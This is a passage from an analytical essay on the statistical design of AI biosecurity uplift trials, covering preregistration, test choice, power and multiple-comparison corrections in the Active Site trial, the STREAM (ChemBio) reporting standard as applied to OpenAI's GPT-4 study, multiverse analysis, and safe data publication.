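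Hong and colleagues registered their laboratory trial before participants began, with completion of the three core tasks as the only primary endpoint. They registered a detailed statistical analysis plan after the trial had started but before unblinding, when the analysts learn who was in which arm. Until then, only two study coordinators knew the assignments. They collected the samples but did not help assess them, and staff mixed samples from both arms before testing.

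The researchers made two notable changes before unblinding. They replaced the z-test they had registered with Fisher's exact test, because too few people succeeded at some tasks for the z-test's normal approximation to be reliable. After the trial had ended, they also cut the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because the limited materials they had supplied made the original threshold unrealistic. They based the new threshold on what their own staff could achieve.

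Changes like these need not raise the false-positive rate, even if the researchers have seen all the results. If the model has no effect, random assignment is unrelated to who succeeded, so a threshold chosen without knowing the arms cannot systematically favour one of them. The new threshold can still change what the trial measures, since a fifth of the original yield is an easier target.

The change of test didn't affect the primary result. For the core tasks, the ordinary z-test gives a p-value of about 0.64 and Fisher's test gives 0.76. But the change did affect whether the cell culture result was significant at 0.05. Among all 153 participants, the ordinary z-test gives about 0.042, while Fisher's test gives 0.059. (A z-test with the common continuity correction also gives about 0.059.) The shortage of successes didn't justify changing the test for cell culture, where 95 people succeeded.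 A critic could have accused the researchers of hiding an uplift if they had switched tests after unblinding, but that accusation has little force because they switched before.

The trial was registered, but too few people completed the core tasks to give it much statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with models, or about 14 and 31 people. Only five people completed the tasks with the internet alone, and four with models. The researchers later calculated that, at the internet-only arm's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

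Their planning figures also show how hard it is to choose a single task in advance. They assumed that models would raise success by 27 percentage points in molecular cloning but by only 5 points in cell culture. Observed success with models was about 3 points lower in cloning and about 14 points higher in cell culture. If they had made the most promising task the primary endpoint, they would have registered cloning and found no improvement.

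The plan named success at cell culture, cloning, virus production and RNA quantification as four secondary outcomes. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing all four. They argued that each outcome reflects "a distinct laboratory skill", so a correction would be "overly conservative".

The first half of this reason has some merit. A claim about cell culture differs from a claim about cloning, and Rubin would allow a separate alpha of 0.05 for each. But the second half is harder to defend when the skills are distinct, because a Bonferroni correction is overly conservative when tests largely repeat each other. If the four outcomes were independent, the correction would hold the chance of any false positive at 4.9%, close to the intended 5%. Without the correction, that chance would be 18.5%. The outcomes were in fact related, so the true uncorrected chance is probably lower than 18.5%.

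The decision matters for one result, cell culture among regular attenders, where the p-value of 0.025 is above the Bonferroni-corrected alpha of 0.0125 for four outcomes. The result would also not be significant under Holm's method or the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because both compare the smallest p-value with 0.0125 and the other three p-values are all above 0.2. Two more successes in the model arm would have made the result significant after correction.

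Hong and colleagues present all four tasks side by side in their main chart, which makes uncorrected p-values easier to defend. But their discussion states that access to models "did improve cell culture performance", which singles out the best of the four results. Goeman objected to this kind of selection.

The evidence on speed is slightly stronger. A log-rank test, which compares how soon people in each arm succeed, gave a one-sided p-value of 0.012 for cell culture. This is significant after correcting for the four secondary tasks (alpha = 0.0125), but not after correcting for all five tasks in the trial (alpha = 0.010). The researchers had specified the timing comparisons in advance but labelled them exploratory.

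Readers can make these calculations because Hong and colleagues published so many of their results. Their tables on success, milestones and timing contain 31 p-values comparing the arms, and four are below 0.05. If models made no difference, one or two would fall below 0.05 by chance. But three of the four concern cell culture, so they are closer to one finding measured three ways than to three separate findings.

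### What STREAM requires

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, is a standard for how developers report chemical and biological evaluations. It has 28 criteria, and a report gets a full point, half a point or nothing for each. The points measure how much a developer discloses, so a poor evaluation can score well if the report describes it fully.

Several criteria apply to disputes like the one over footnote C. A developer should state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it set them before running the evaluation. It should report uncertainty with any summary score, such as the mean or maximum, and explain why it chose that summary. It should also state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it preregistered that interpretation.

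Version 1 covers benchmarks, in which a model answers questions by itself, and its creators warn that it is not sufficient for human uplift studies. An appendix gives preliminary advice for those studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It advises developers to explain how they chose the task and recruited participants, what they mean by a "novice", and what they did to stop people from breaking the rules of their arm. Developers should also describe participants' training and experience with AI, the models they used, and whether safeguards were active.

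OpenAI published its trial 19 months before the standard existed, so it could not have been expected to follow it. The comparison below is meant only to identify information that readers still lack.

| Item | What OpenAI disclosed | What its text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individuals seeking information about known threats | How much uplift would be dangerous |
| Score of concern | 8 out of 10 for accuracy | Whether it chose 8 in advance |
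| Grading | Blinding, and the main grader's qualifications | How often graders disagreed |
| Uncertainty | That the mean gains were not significant | Intervals and p-values for those gains |
| Power | That only very large effects were detectable | How large |
| Use of AI | Training, model versions, refusals and missing tools | Little of importance |
| Pre-registration | Nothing | Whether any analysis plan existed |

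OpenAI does best on the items specific to uplift studies. It also reports that a proctor watched the experts' screens for rule-breaking. Its gaps are mostly in the statistics.

Following STREAM would not have closed all of these gaps. None of its 28 checklist items covers how many tests the developer ran or how it corrected for them, so a developer could get full marks and still leave readers unable to calculate the corrected alpha. For uplift studies, STREAM's appendix refers developers to guidelines from other fields, including CONSORT, the medical standard for reporting randomised trials, which Hong and colleagues followed.

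### Running every defensible analysis

When researchers haven't fixed the analysis in advance, they can still run a multiverse analysis. They list the defensible options for each analytic choice, run every combination and publish all the results, so that readers can see which choices the conclusion depends on.

A grid for OpenAI's trial could look like this:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Cohort | Experts, students, or both pooled |
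| Metric | Accuracy or completeness |
| Stages | A total, or each stage separately |
| Summary | Mean, ranks, or number of scores of at least 8 |
| Correction | None, or Bonferroni for 2, 10 or 50 tests |

This gives 144 combinations. The next table shows whether each of the 24 that use mean accuracy would give a significant result, assuming the same gain in every stage and the same invented spread and correlation as before.

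| Cohort | Scores tested | P-value | No correction | 2 tests | 10 tests | 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Total | 0.012 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Students | Total | 0.25 | No | No | No | No |
| Both | Total | 0.018 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Experts | One stage | 0.06 | No | No | No | No |
| Students | One stage | 0.33 | No | No | No | No |
| Both | One stage | 0.08 | No | No | No | No |

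Four of the 24 combinations are significant. All four use the total and include the experts, and none remains significant after correction for ten tests. Analysing the experts alone or pooling the cohorts makes no difference in this illustration, so critics could concentrate on the use of the total and the number of tests in the family.

The fraction means little on its own, because it depends on which combinations are in the grid. Leaving out the students would raise it from four in 24 to four in 16 without any change in the evidence, and neither figure is the probability that GPT-4 helps. Some combinations are also less sensible than others. For example, correcting one total for 50 tests makes sense only if somebody wants to make a claim about all 50. Researchers should ideally register the grid as well, because someone who wanted a reassuring result could fill it with weak analyses.

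To get a single p-value from the whole grid, researchers can shuffle the arm labels at random within each cohort, rerun all the analyses and count the significant results. Repeating this thousands of times shows how many chance alone would produce. If only 2% of shuffles give at least as many as the real labels do, the p-value is about 0.02. Each participant's scores stay together in every shuffle, so the method accounts for the correlation between stages that undermined Marcus's coin flips.

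No uplift trial discussed here includes a full multiverse analysis. The closest is in the Active Site trial, where Hong and colleagues fitted four models to the same results. The models differed in whether they pooled information across tasks and whether they included a term for each participant's skill. They gave broadly similar estimates of the overall effect but different estimates for individual tasks. The researchers chose among the models by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Including participants' skill greatly improved the predictions, while pooling across tasks made little difference. Readers who distrust pooling can look at the results from the models without it, although all four models were post hoc.

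### What researchers can publish safely

A table with one anonymous row per participant, giving the cohort, the arm and the 25 measurements, would be enough to rerun OpenAI's analysis. The table would contain no hazardous material, because the hazards are in the tasks, rubrics and answers, most of which OpenAI withheld. OpenAI's report refers readers to raw data in an appendix, which is the right approach for the scores.

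Publishing scores carries some risk. They show at which stage a model helps most, which might interest an attacker, but OpenAI had already charted the averages for each stage. A record of which individual steps the model helped with would be more sensitive. The table should also leave out ages and qualifications, which could identify people in a group of 50 vetted experts.

Outsiders who see only the scores can check the statistical tests but not the grading. Walsh warned that reducing written answers to numbers creates its own problems, which nobody can judge without seeing some of the answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes that developers show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about them. Developers can also pre-register privately by giving their plan to a credible third party, so secrecy is a poor reason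 for having no plan.

Outside reviewers of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 made similar requests in 2026. They agreed with the company's conclusion about new weapons, but wanted it to recruit more experts, expand its human-run evaluations and let a third party examine the evidence it had not published. They also expected human-run evaluations to become impractical as models improve faster. The Active Site trial, for example, tested models from the summer of 2025, but its results did not appear until the following February.

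Reusing a registered plan for each new model would save some of that time and keep the endpoint the same across releases. But repeated and larger trials expose more people to information about biological threats, so developers have good reason to share results and avoid running the same trial twice.
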